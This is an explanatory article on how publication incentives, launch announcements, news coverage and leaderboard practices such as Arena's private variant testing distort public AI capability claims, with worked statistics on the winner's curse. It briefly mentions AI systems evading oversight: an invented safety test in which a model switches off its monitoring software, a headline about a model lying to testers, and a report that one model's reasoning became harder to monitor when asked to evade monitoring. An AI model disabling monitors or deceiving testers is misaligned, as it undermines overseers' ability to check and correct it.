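# How news attention and publication incentives shape which AI capability claims the public sees

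## What decides which AI results the public hears about?

Companies test an AI model many times before they release it, and outside researchers continue testing it afterwards. Most people see only a few of the results, usually in a headline, a chart in a company's announcement or a shared post. Several groups influence which results reach the public, and each has its own reasons to prefer some over others. This can create a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the cases a person sees differ systematically from the cases that exist. For example, a seaside town's postcards can give a misleading impression of its weather because they mostly show sunny days, even if every photograph is genuine.

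AI results reach the public as capability claims, which are statements that an AI system can do a certain task with a certain reliability. An example is "This model repaired 62 of 100 faulty programs."

### What a test result contains

Suppose a company got the 62 by giving its new model 100 faulty programs and counting a repair as successful if the program then passed a set of automatic checks. The programs and checks together form a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions", but readers easily overlook those conditions.

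A model's test results depend partly on the harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions during the test. A model will usually repair more programs if the harness lets it run each one and read the error message than if it has to write fixes without running them. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude developer Anthropic, therefore treats a test of an agent (a model that acts through tools over many steps) as a test of the harness and model together.

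Another factor is elicitation, the effort testers make to get a model's best performance. They might tell the model to plan before it writes, or have it produce ten repairs and keep the best one. According to *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the AI Security Institute, the UK government's AI testing body, such techniques can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. A test with too little elicitation can therefore make a strong model look weak. Testers can also make a model look stronger than it is. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), joint guidance from government evaluators in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises testers not to tune their prompts on the same items they use for the reported score, because that score would then partly reflect the tuning.

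An agent's reported success rate also depends on how attempts are counted, even when every figure is accurate. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of its tries. Its chance of succeeding three times in a row is about 42%, while its chance of succeeding at least once in three tries is, by the same arithmetic, about 98%.

A benchmark has what psychologists call construct validity if it measures the ability in its name. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led review, examined 445 benchmarks for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The reviewers started with 46,114 papers from the proceedings of six leading conferences, narrowed these by keyword, used a language model to discard irrelevant ones and assigned the rest to 29 specialists. For each benchmark, the specialists recorded what its makers meant to measure, which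 tasks they used to measure it, how they scored the answers and what they concluded.

Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In the others, a reader cannot tell whether a lead of two or three points is due to chance. Just over half of all the papers (53.4%) offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

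The reviewers use the example of GSM8K, a popular collection of school maths word problems. They judged it a generally valid measure of performance on school maths, but models do significantly worse on similar new questions, probably because the original questions were in the training data. A good score on school maths problems is also not enough evidence to conclude that a model "reasons logically".

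Most papers in the review had only one specialist coder, and where there were two, their agreement was moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so its percentages may not apply to the tests in a launch announcement.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to test whether benchmarks with the same label rank models in a similar order. "Reasoning" benchmarks agreed with "knowledge" benchmarks about as well as the benchmarks within each group agreed with one another, which suggests that the two labels do not pick out separate abilities. Safety benchmarks with the same label often disagreed, though the researchers caution that this may be because a concept such as bias has many sides.

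BBQ is a test for social bias. A typical item tells the model that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly, and accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. Answer format also affects scores. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), switching identical items between open-ended and multiple-choice formats changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points.

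So the company's 62 needs interpreting before anyone has decided whether to mention it.

### Five stages from the laboratory to a reader's memory

A result exists only if someone runs the test. Inside a company, the people who train and evaluate the model choose the tests, and they want ones that show where to improve it and whether it is ready for release. Outside evaluators have to answer a client's or a government's question within a budget. Both groups have reason to favour tasks that software can mark. The International Network warns that automation can create "selection pressure towards constructs that are readily machine-scoreable", and in the Oxford-led review 81.3% of benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matching against a stored answer. Program repair is easy to score automatically, but deciding which of a hospital's software faults to fix first is not, so the company may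 never test it and the public won't hear whether the model is good at it.

The developer then decides where to report the 62. It might appear in a table deep inside the system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and known risks at release, or at the top of the announcement that customers and investors read. Whoever writes the announcement has to consider sales, funding and reputation, while those who write the system card have a different readership and gain more from looking candid. Tests that showed no progress are the most likely to be left out at this stage, along with the harnesses and prompts that worked badly. The International Network advises evaluators to record the settings they tried and discarded, and the AI Security Institute has its researchers share negative results with one another so that nobody repeats the work. Outsiders may not see any of these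 records, and settled customs don't yet fill the gap. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

Which test a developer reports can matter as much as which score. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias benchmark reported in recent commercial releases. If it measures reasoning, as they argue, many buyers have been mistaking it for evidence about prejudice.

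The third stage is publication in a paper that other researchers can examine and cite. Researchers decide what to write up, and reviewers and editors decide what to accept. Research careers depend on papers, and a new or striking finding is easier to publish than a null result, in which a study fails to find the effect it looked for. This leads to publication bias, the tendency for some results, usually positive or striking ones, to be published more often than others. If ten groups test whether an AI tutor raises exam marks, and only the one that finds a rise publishes its result, anyone who searches the literature will find a single, favourable study. A company can skip this stage by posting its own result on its website, but it then also skips the reviewers who might have asked about the harness.

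Reporters and editors choose at the fourth stage. They work to deadlines, often start from a company's announcement, and need new stories that an audience will follow, so a result that changes nothing gives them little to write about. The conditions on a result also tend to be dropped because headlines have no room for them, and some are lost before a journalist is involved. In the Oxford-led review, 78.2% of the papers defined what they were measuring, and 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning that experts disagree about the concept. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), the press release for the same paper, describes around half of the benchmarks as measuring abstract ideas "without clearly defining what those terms mean", which confuses disputed definitions with missing ones. The error is small, but it came from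 a university publicising a paper about careful measurement. The company's result could be distorted in the same way and become "AI now fixes most software bugs".

Readers and platforms make the last selection. Readers share, vote and remember, while platforms use ranking software to choose what to show them. People who post want a response from others, and platforms want people to stay. Both incentives favor salient claims, which people readily notice and remember, whatever the strength of the evidence. After a week, "AI model lied to its testers" is easier to retell than "Error rate on invoices falls from 9% to 7%", although the second claim may rest on a thousand times as many trials. Qualifications and later corrections almost always have low salience. A month later, a reader of the software story may remember only that AI can fix programs, and not the number, model or company involved.

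The stages do not always run in this order, and later ones can influence earlier ones. For example, a company that expects buyers and journalists to recognise a certain benchmark has a reason to run it instead of a better but lesser-known one.

### False claims, overstated claims and unrepresentative sets

People who complain about AI hype, or about AI scaremongering, often run together three different faults.

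A claim can be false, for example if a company reports that its model repaired 82 programs when the model repaired 62. Someone with access to the records can discover this, and the company can correct it.

A true result can be stated too broadly. The Oxford Internet Institute gives the example of a model that scores well on multiple-choice questions from medical exams, after which people credit it with the expertise of a doctor. Passing exams is a small part of what doctors do, and reports can avoid this overstatement by specifying the model, questions and format tested. Overstatement can also make AI look worse than it is. For example, a model might solve a logic puzzle but get the required answer format wrong, and a reader might conclude that it cannot reason.

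The remaining fault, and the main subject here, lies in a set of claims as a whole. Every claim in the set may be true and carefully worded, but the set can still mislead because the missing claims would have looked different.

In an invented case, the company from the earlier example honestly runs twenty tests on its new model, including one on program repair. It reports twelve results in the system card. Journalists cover a few of these, and after some weeks the public knows of three: the model beats experienced professionals at reviewing contracts, it beats them at spotting fraud, and in a safety test it switched off the software monitoring it.

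| Outcome of the test | Tests run | In the system card | Known to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better than experienced professionals | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Better than the previous model, but below professionals | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| No clear change from the previous model | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Worse than the previous model | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Alarming behaviour in a safety test | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 12 | 3 |

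The three stories contain no factual errors, but the model outperforms professionals in two of the three tests they cover and in only three of the full twenty. The public has heard of none of the ten tests in which the model did worse than its predecessor or showed no clear gain. If three of the twenty tests had been picked at random, the chance of getting two wins over professionals and the alarming result would have been about 1 in 380.

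No one in this example needs to have lied or meant to mislead. The company left out eight results, most of them dull. Journalists chose what was new, and readers shared what struck them. Their choices made the model look more capable and more dangerous than it would have looked from all twenty tests, but selection can also make a model look worse. If people had been disappointed with AI at the time, the two tests in which the model got worse might have leaked and become the story, along with an embarrassing failure at contract review. The public would then have underrated the same model, even though the reports were just as accurate.

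The harm from missing results depends on what a person wants to know. If a security officer wants to know whether the model can switch off its monitor, one well-run test in which it does so is enough, and the other nineteen tests don't change that answer. But an employer who wants to know how the model would do across ordinary office work needs the unreported results too.

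## What do AI companies announce, and what do they leave out?

When OpenAI released the model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, it published a blog post with a table of 40 benchmark results. The company had to decide which tests to show, which rival models to compare with Astra, how to run each test and when to publish. Companies make these decisions at every launch, mostly in private. Astra is a useful case because archived versions of the post survive and the owner of one benchmark published its own figures the same day.

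### What goes into the table

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* opens with near-perfect scores in mathematics, puzzle games and hacking. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed that OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Yet the announcement's results table has no row for GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark of such work in 44 occupations, as EconoTimes (2026) noted. Outsiders can't tell whether Astra did badly on it, OpenAI thought it was out of date, or nobody ran it.

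The table compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and with four rival models, three from Anthropic's Claude family and one from Google. It has no column for Meta, whose Muse Spark 1.3 ranks above Astra on a combined index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. OpenAI gave no figure for any rival in 13 of the 40 rows. It said some of these were blank because two of the Claude models refuse most of the questions in three biology and chemistry benchmarks. The table also includes five rows in which Astra trails at least one rival. One is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions on which Astra scored 57.2% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%.

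Companies have more choice over the harness and computing budget. OpenAI reported each score at whichever reasoning effort (roughly, how long the model may think) gave the highest figure. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, scores for rivals usually come from published leaderboards, so they may reflect quite different settings. Anthropic adjusts tests too. According to OpenAI's footnotes, Claude's scores on BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, were obtained with three modifications described in Anthropic's system card. A company can also try several private versions of a model on Arena, a site where users choose between chatbots' answers, and publish only the best score.

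A company can also base a big claim on a small lead. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* gives the example of Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic announced as "leading the frontier of general intelligence". On a benchmark of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions, Opus scored 86.8% and OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 86.4%. If the questions were a random sample, chance alone would often produce a gap that size between two equally good models. On a harder test, Opus led by 50.45% to 35.7%, which is much more difficult to explain by chance.

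Companies also choose when to announce their models. Axios reported that Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models in the week of Astra's launch, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* cites the *Financial Times* as reporting that Astra arrived ahead of a planned stock-market listing. A company can choose when to reveal its ties to a test, too. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished maths problems, and apparently told its maker, Epoch AI, to keep the funding quiet until the day OpenAI unveiled its o3 model. At the unveiling, o3 scored a little over 25% on FrontierMath, where earlier models had scored less than 2%.

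Launch-day figures can change after publication. OpenAI withdrew the Astra post soon after publishing it and put it back with different numbers, which Forlini traced through archived copies. Astra's rate on an internal hallucination test, where lower is better, went from 4.2% to 2% and then back to 4.2%. Claude Fable 5.1's FrontierMath score fell from 87.8% to 78% before OpenAI raised it again. Other edits favored Anthropic, raising two of its models' scores on a healthcare test. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that it had made fixes so that the figures were its best estimates. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised, since test settings often change in the last days before a launch. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed out that a company can rerun tests quickly under new conditions and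 that better numbers help its marketing. OpenAI reversed the most flattering of these changes, so haste explains them at least as well as intent does. Still, anyone who copied the 2% figure that evening got a hallucination rate less than half the final one.

### Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI agent into simple game-like environments without instructions, so the agent has to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. The benchmark's owner, the ARC Prize Foundation, scores a model by how efficiently it acts compared with people, so a score of 99.9% reflects more than the share of games it solved.

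ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same minimal interface for every company's model, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off.

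| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The harness mattered far more than the effort setting. With the adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points higher than it did at maximum effort in the Standard harness, and the run cost less (about $23,500 against $26,100). The headline figure of 99.9% is the highest of six scores. Forlini reported that a draft OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch had 98.6%, which matches ARC Prize's figure for maximum effort. OpenAI may simply have switched from that setting to the highest-scoring one.

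OpenAI had already argued for its own settings in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old messages, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the benchmark's public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI trains and sells its models with both settings on, so it argued that tests without them understate what customers get.

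The argument is fair, and ARC Prize accepted enough of it to start reporting both results. It kept the Standard harness because a shared interface lets it compare models on equal terms, and because it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. Someone choosing between companies' models needs the 62.7% result, while a developer who wants to know what Astra can do with OpenAI's own tools has good reason to look at the 99.9%.

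OpenAI's table, however, compares Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which comes from the Standard harness. The gain looks like 92 points, but it was 55 when both models used that harness. By OpenAI's own July argument, 7.8% was too low a figure for Sol. The gain with the adapter can't be calculated from these numbers, because Sol's 38.3% comes from the public games and Astra's 99.9% from a separate set. The comparison with Anthropic has a similar weakness. Claude Opus 5 is listed at 30.2%, but The Next Web reported that the same model completed every level with a harness built by Nvidia. OpenAI mentioned Astra's harness in a footnote, which described two changed settings that "better match real-world performance" but left out Astra's 62.7% on the Standard harness.

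Press reports presented the scores differently. On launch day, Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, put the lower figure first. The Next Web (2026) compared 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% without a caveat, and later corrected itself at length. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* used 99.9% but explained the harness and also gave 62.7%. Axios led with the AGI remark and gave no ARC-AGI-3 score. These articles are too few to establish which number most readers saw, though The Next Web later judged that the comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% had spread.

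ARC Prize itself led with 63% in its social media post, which Marcus (2026) reproduced in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. It called Astra a "noticeable step-function change" in what leading models can do, but added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched the benchmark, it had said that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and most real work doesn't. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI companies' claims, complained that enthusiasts got an early look at the model and sceptics did not. If he is right, the people best prepared to question the figures on launch day had had less time than the enthusiasts to study the model.

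### Counting what is missing

Outsiders can count the tests that companies chose to show, but not the ones they ran and left out. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded all 231 benchmarks mentioned in the announcements of 139 model releases by 11 developers in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were each used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. Even the most popular, a mathematics competition called AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements.

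A buyer comparing two new models will often find that their makers reported different tests. Even when companies report the same test, they may describe it as measuring different things. LiveCodeBench was designed to test programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way, and others listed it under headings such as "reasoning". Companies also seem willing to keep reporting a test after it has been criticised. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that 29% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the mentions of the test that Baack and colleagues found came after that estimate.

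The count covers announcements but not system cards, so a benchmark missing from a launch post may still appear in a longer document. Many omissions are harmless. A company has no reason to report an audio test for a text-only model, and a March launch post can't include a test published the following November. The figures show that readers should expect gaps, so any one gap is hard to interpret.

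*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of disclosure, such as whether a company reveals the computing power behind its main model and whether outsiders could rerun its capability tests. The index's average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14.

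Changes to the index explain part of the fall from 58 to 40. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) states that the team rewrote the indicators for 2025 and made several of them stricter. The team also added companies, including xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. In 2024 every company in the index reported on itself, but in 2025 the researchers had to gather the information on six of the 13 themselves, and companies that write their own reports tend to score higher. Companies already in the index also fell, OpenAI by 14 points, Meta by 29 and Mistral by 37, so the new entrants don't explain the whole decline. Some companies also stopped disclosing information, such as AI21 Labs, which published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies probably did become less open, but the 18-point fall is a poor estimate of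 how much.

Wan and colleagues found that developers usually publish evaluation results but say too little about their methods for an outsider to repeat the work. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. Reuel and Hardy found a similar gap in Astra's system card, which did not state how many items the hallucination test contained. There is even less information about harm. According to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that reviewed 13 organisations, the public knows more than ever about how people use AI but does not know how common harms and serious incidents are.

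### Research that companies hold back

Companies can also delay or withhold papers written by their own researchers. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, from interviews with current and former research scientists at Google DeepMind, that the laboratory had tightened its internal review. Papers on generative AI that managers considered strategic now faced a six-month delay. Some of the scientists said the company had become reluctant to release work that helped competitors or made its Gemini models look worse than rival models. Google DeepMind replied that it remained committed to research and that its updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish.

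In December 2025, *WIRED* reported that OpenAI had grown more hesitant to publish economic research on possible harms from AI, such as job losses, according to people close to the company. Tom Cunningham, an economist who left that September, had told colleagues in a parting message that the team was being pulled between rigorous analysis and advocacy for the company. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in an internal memo that OpenAI should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research about them. A spokesperson said the team's work was rigorous and covered disruption as well as benefits.

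Both accounts rest mainly on insiders, many of them anonymous, and people who leave a company unhappy are more likely to talk to a reporter than people who are content there. Neither article could include a list of withheld papers for others to check. The accounts describe companies delaying some papers to keep training methods from competitors and holding back others because the findings are unwelcome. The first practice hides how a model works, while the second changes what the public believes about the model's quality or effects.

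### Why silence doesn't give a company away

According to one argument in economics, selective silence should be pointless. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), showed that a seller who withholds information can reveal it anyway, because sensible buyers assume the worst.

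Suppose ten companies have each run the same safety test, and their scores are 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100. Each can publish its true score or say nothing. If all ten stay silent, buyers can only assume the average, 55, so every company with 60 or more gains by publishing. Buyers then know that the silent companies have scores between 10 and 50, and they assume 30. The companies with 40 and 50 now publish, which lowers the assumed score to 20, so the company with 30 publishes too. The remaining two average 15, so the company with 20 publishes as well. Only the company with 10 is left, and buyers can infer its score from its silence. Economists call this process unravelling.

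A company's silence about a test score reveals a bad result if publishing has no downside, companies can't lie, and buyers know the score exists and draw the right conclusion. Most of these conditions are doubtful for AI launches. Buyers rarely know which tests a company ran, and an honest company may have a good reason to withhold information. A detailed account of how a model broke into a browser could help criminals do the same. OpenAI says Astra found two unknown software flaws during testing, and it reported them to the software's maintainers, who need time to fix them before anyone publishes the details. Published benchmark questions can end up in training data and spoil the test. Training methods are trade secrets that a company may have spent a great deal to develop. When some honest companies have reasons like these, buyers can no longer treat silence as an admission, so a company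 can withhold a bad result without revealing that it has one.

AI companies sometimes publish unflattering results. OpenAI reported in the launch post, and in more detail in the system card, that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's when testers asked the model to evade monitoring. The company said it took the decline seriously. Readers can infer little from this disclosure about whether the other test results are complete.

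Even when all the conditions hold, people may not be suspicious enough of silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin (2021), tested this in the laboratory. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could show it to a second player or stay silent, but could not lie. The second player then guessed the number. The first player earned more when the guess was high, and the second earned more when it was accurate. In theory, the first player should reveal every number above 1, and the second should treat silence as a 1.

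In practice, players showed high numbers and often hid low ones. The guessers lowered their guesses when a number was hidden, but on average not by enough, so players gained by hiding low numbers. The players who hid numbers had a fairly accurate idea of how the others would guess, which suggests that they were exploiting a mistake they expected. Guessers became more sceptical when they learned the true number after each round and had many rounds to practise. Readers of launch announcements seldom get such feedback, since the results a company left out may never appear. The guessers also knew that there was a number to hide, whereas someone reading a table of 40 benchmarks doesn't know what a forty-first row would have contained, or whether anyone ran the test.

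## How much does reporting only the best result raise a score?

Outsiders can't see the results a company leaves out, but they can calculate how much leaving them out would raise the published score under given assumptions. In the simplest case, a company privately tests several versions of a model and reports only the highest score. The unreported versions are called hidden variants.

### Picking the luckiest of 27

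Suppose a company trains 27 variants of a model with slightly different settings. Each would get two-thirds of the answers right on an endless supply of similar questions, but the company has only 1,000. By chance, some variants will do better than others on those questions, so their scores will scatter around 66.7%. The typical size of this chance error, called the standard error (σ), is about 1.5 percentage points. The company publishes only the highest score.

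Each variant's score is its true score plus σ times a random number that represents luck. That number approximately follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A single draw averages zero, so a company that tests one variant gets its true score on average. The largest of N draws has a higher average, e(N), which is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten and about 2.00 for 27. If the variants' luck is independent, the published score will exceed the true one by σ·e(N) on average, which is 3.0 points in this example. Readers would see about 69.7% for a model whose true score is 66.7%.

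This is the winner's curse. A result chosen because it was the highest tends to overstate the true value, even when every answer is marked correctly. If the company tested the winner again on 1,000 new questions, the score would on average fall back to 66.7%.

Variants of one model are rarely independent, though. They share most of their training, and the company gives them all the same questions, so an easy set raises all their scores together. The correlation ρ measures how far their errors move together, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. To include it, split each variant's luck into a part Z that all the variants share and a part ε of its own:

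score = true score + σ(√ρ · Z + √(1−ρ) · ε)

Z and every ε are separate draws from the standard normal distribution. The square roots keep the standard error at σ and give any two variants a correlation of ρ. Since Z is the same for every variant, the company can't gain from it by choosing among them, and it averages zero. Only the largest ε helps, so

average inflation = σ√(1−ρ) · e(N)

Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, use a model of this kind. In one family of closely related models they measured a correlation of 0.46 by one method and 0.92 by another. With σ at 1.5 points, the formula gives these results:

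| Variants tested | e(N) | Inflation at ρ = 0 | At ρ = 0.46 | At ρ = 0.92 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.31 | 1.70 | 0.65 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 2.20 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.76 | 2.76 | 1.06 |

Most of the inflation comes from the first few variants. Going from 10 variants to 100 adds less than 1.5 points, even when the variants are independent. A longer test helps more, because quadrupling the number of questions would halve σ and therefore the inflation.

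### Luck and real improvement

So far we have assumed that all the variants are equally good. Usually some are better than others, so the highest score partly reflects a real difference. Suppose the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 3 points around the family's average, and the test adds independent errors with the same standard deviation as before, 1.5 points. The variances add up to 9 + 2.25 = 11.25, so the measured scores have a standard deviation of about 3.35 points, and the best of 27 will on average score 6.7 points above the family's average.

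Luck accounts for 20% of the variance (2.25 out of 11.25) and the same share of that lead, or about 1.3 of the 6.7 points. The other 5.4 points are a real improvement. Luck adds less here than the 3.0 points it adds when variants are equally good, because large true differences usually determine which variant scores highest.

When a company publishes its best variant's score, its customers get most of the advertised improvement if it releases that variant and none if it releases an average one.

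### How Arena turns votes into ratings

The best-documented case of private testing comes from Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. A user types a request, receives answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Arena counts only votes cast before it reveals the models' names, which limits the influence of reputation.

Counting wins would be unfair to a model that happened to face strong opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model one rating and assumes that the difference between two ratings determines how often one beats the other. If a model's rating is d points above its opponent's, its expected share of wins is

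1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A model rated 100 points above another wins 64% of the time, and one rated 400 points above wins 91% of the time. The software finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. It can rate two models that have never been compared directly, because the method assumes that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, A will tend to beat C.

For evenly matched models, a rating's standard error is about 347 points divided by the square root of the number of votes. After 3,000 votes it is 6.3 points, and a company that tests many variants can benefit from errors of this size by publishing only the highest score.

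### The dispute over private testing

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), a group led by researchers at the AI company Cohere, accused Arena of favouring a few large developers. They analysed records of about 2 million votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers. The records didn't include private tests, so they also wrote a program that collected 5,864 comparisons from the site between January and March 2025. They used it to send the anonymous models a question about their identity, and many of the replies included the developer's name.

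On the main leaderboard, the researchers identified 10 private variants from Google, 7 from Amazon and none from academic laboratories. They identified 27 from Meta, which was then about to release its Llama 4 models. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images.

A model's answer about who made it is weak evidence. Some of Arena's own experimental systems claimed to come from OpenAI or Google, and the researchers had to reassign them. The count may also be too low, because they could not identify the makers of 14 other private models. More importantly, they never saw the private variants' scores, so they could show that Meta had 27 variants to choose from but not how much it gained by choosing.

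The paper estimates the possible gain by simulation and gives two quite different figures. A summary puts it at about 100 points from ten variants, while the detailed account gives about 50 points from 20. The two figures probably come from different versions of the simulation, since Arena said it was working with the researchers to amend some claims. The result depends almost entirely on how much the variants' scores are assumed to differ. By the formula for independent scores, ten variants yield 100 points only if the standard deviation of their scores is about 65 points, and 20 variants yield 50 points only if it is about 27.

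Arena made much the same objection in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*. It argued that the researchers had picked the spread arbitrarily and had mixed real differences between variants with chance errors. Arena sees only the errors as a problem, because it considers helping a company find its best model part of a benchmark's job.

Singh and colleagues and Arena give fairly similar estimates of the inflation for identical variants. Singh and colleagues calculated about 18 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, but their approximation is too high for so few variants, and the exact e(50) of 2.25 gives about 14. Arena reported about 11 from its own simulation. An undeserved lead of 11 to 14 points over an equally good model implies a win rate of about 52% rather than 50%.

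Singh and colleagues count the whole gain as bias even when the variants really differ. In their example, the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the best of 50 gains about 56 points. The exact calculation gives 47 points, only about 4 of which come from luck. Arena was right that the headline figure greatly overstated the illusory gain.

The researchers also tried the tactic on the site itself. They submitted one Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, under two names, and the copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlapped. They did overlap, and if they were 95% margins, two identical copies would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. But this also supports the researchers' argument, because a company that submits two copies and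 keeps the higher rating benefits from this kind of chance difference. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model received 1059 and 1097, a gap that is harder to attribute to chance.

A few points can matter when the leading models' scores are close. Huang, Shen and colleagues found that removing 0.003% of the votes could change which model came first. They looked for the votes whose removal would have the most effect, so removing the same number at random would rarely change the leader.

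Arena's best protection against this inflation is that it keeps collecting votes after a model's release, and these votes aren't selected. If old and new votes count equally, an inflation of 11 points based on 3,000 votes falls to 5.5 after another 3,000 and to about 1 after 27,000. The error is still largest at launch, when a company is most likely to advertise the rating.

The argument about helping companies find their best model also depends on the public getting that model. In April 2025 Arena said that the Llama 4 Maverick on its leaderboard was a version Meta had customised to appeal to human voters. Arena said Meta should have made this clearer and promised to add the publicly downloadable version (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The customised model may have earned its rating fairly, but people could learn little from that rating about the model they could download.

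Even a released model's real gain on Arena may not carry over to other work. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test built from Arena users' questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the benefits on other tasks were limited. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the experiment can't show how human voters would have reacted.

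Both sides had something to gain. Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and the study began after they noticed that Arena was showing one of their models to users less often than its rivals. They disclosed this. Arena relies on AI companies for early access to new models. It denied favouring anyone and said that any developer could test as many variants as its capacity allowed, under a policy that had been public since March 2024. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues said that Cohere had submitted private variants only for their experiments.

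In its first public reply, Arena stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. This disappointed Willison because a company could still submit dozens of models and release only the one with the highest score.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the version of its rules dated April 30, still allows companies to test several variants before release, with no fixed limit. Arena gives them the results privately, and they can withdraw a variant before it has enough votes for a rating. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and to set a limit, for example three variants at a time. Arena has instead expanded its warning label. In 2025 it planned to mark a score as provisional only if the company had tested more than ten models in parallel, and to remove the mark after 2,000 fresh votes. Arena now labels a score as preliminary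 if it tested the model anonymously before release. The label stays until the model has "enough fresh votes", but the rules don't give a number. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an undated copy of the rules, has the same provisions.

### How many hidden variants can a lead survive?

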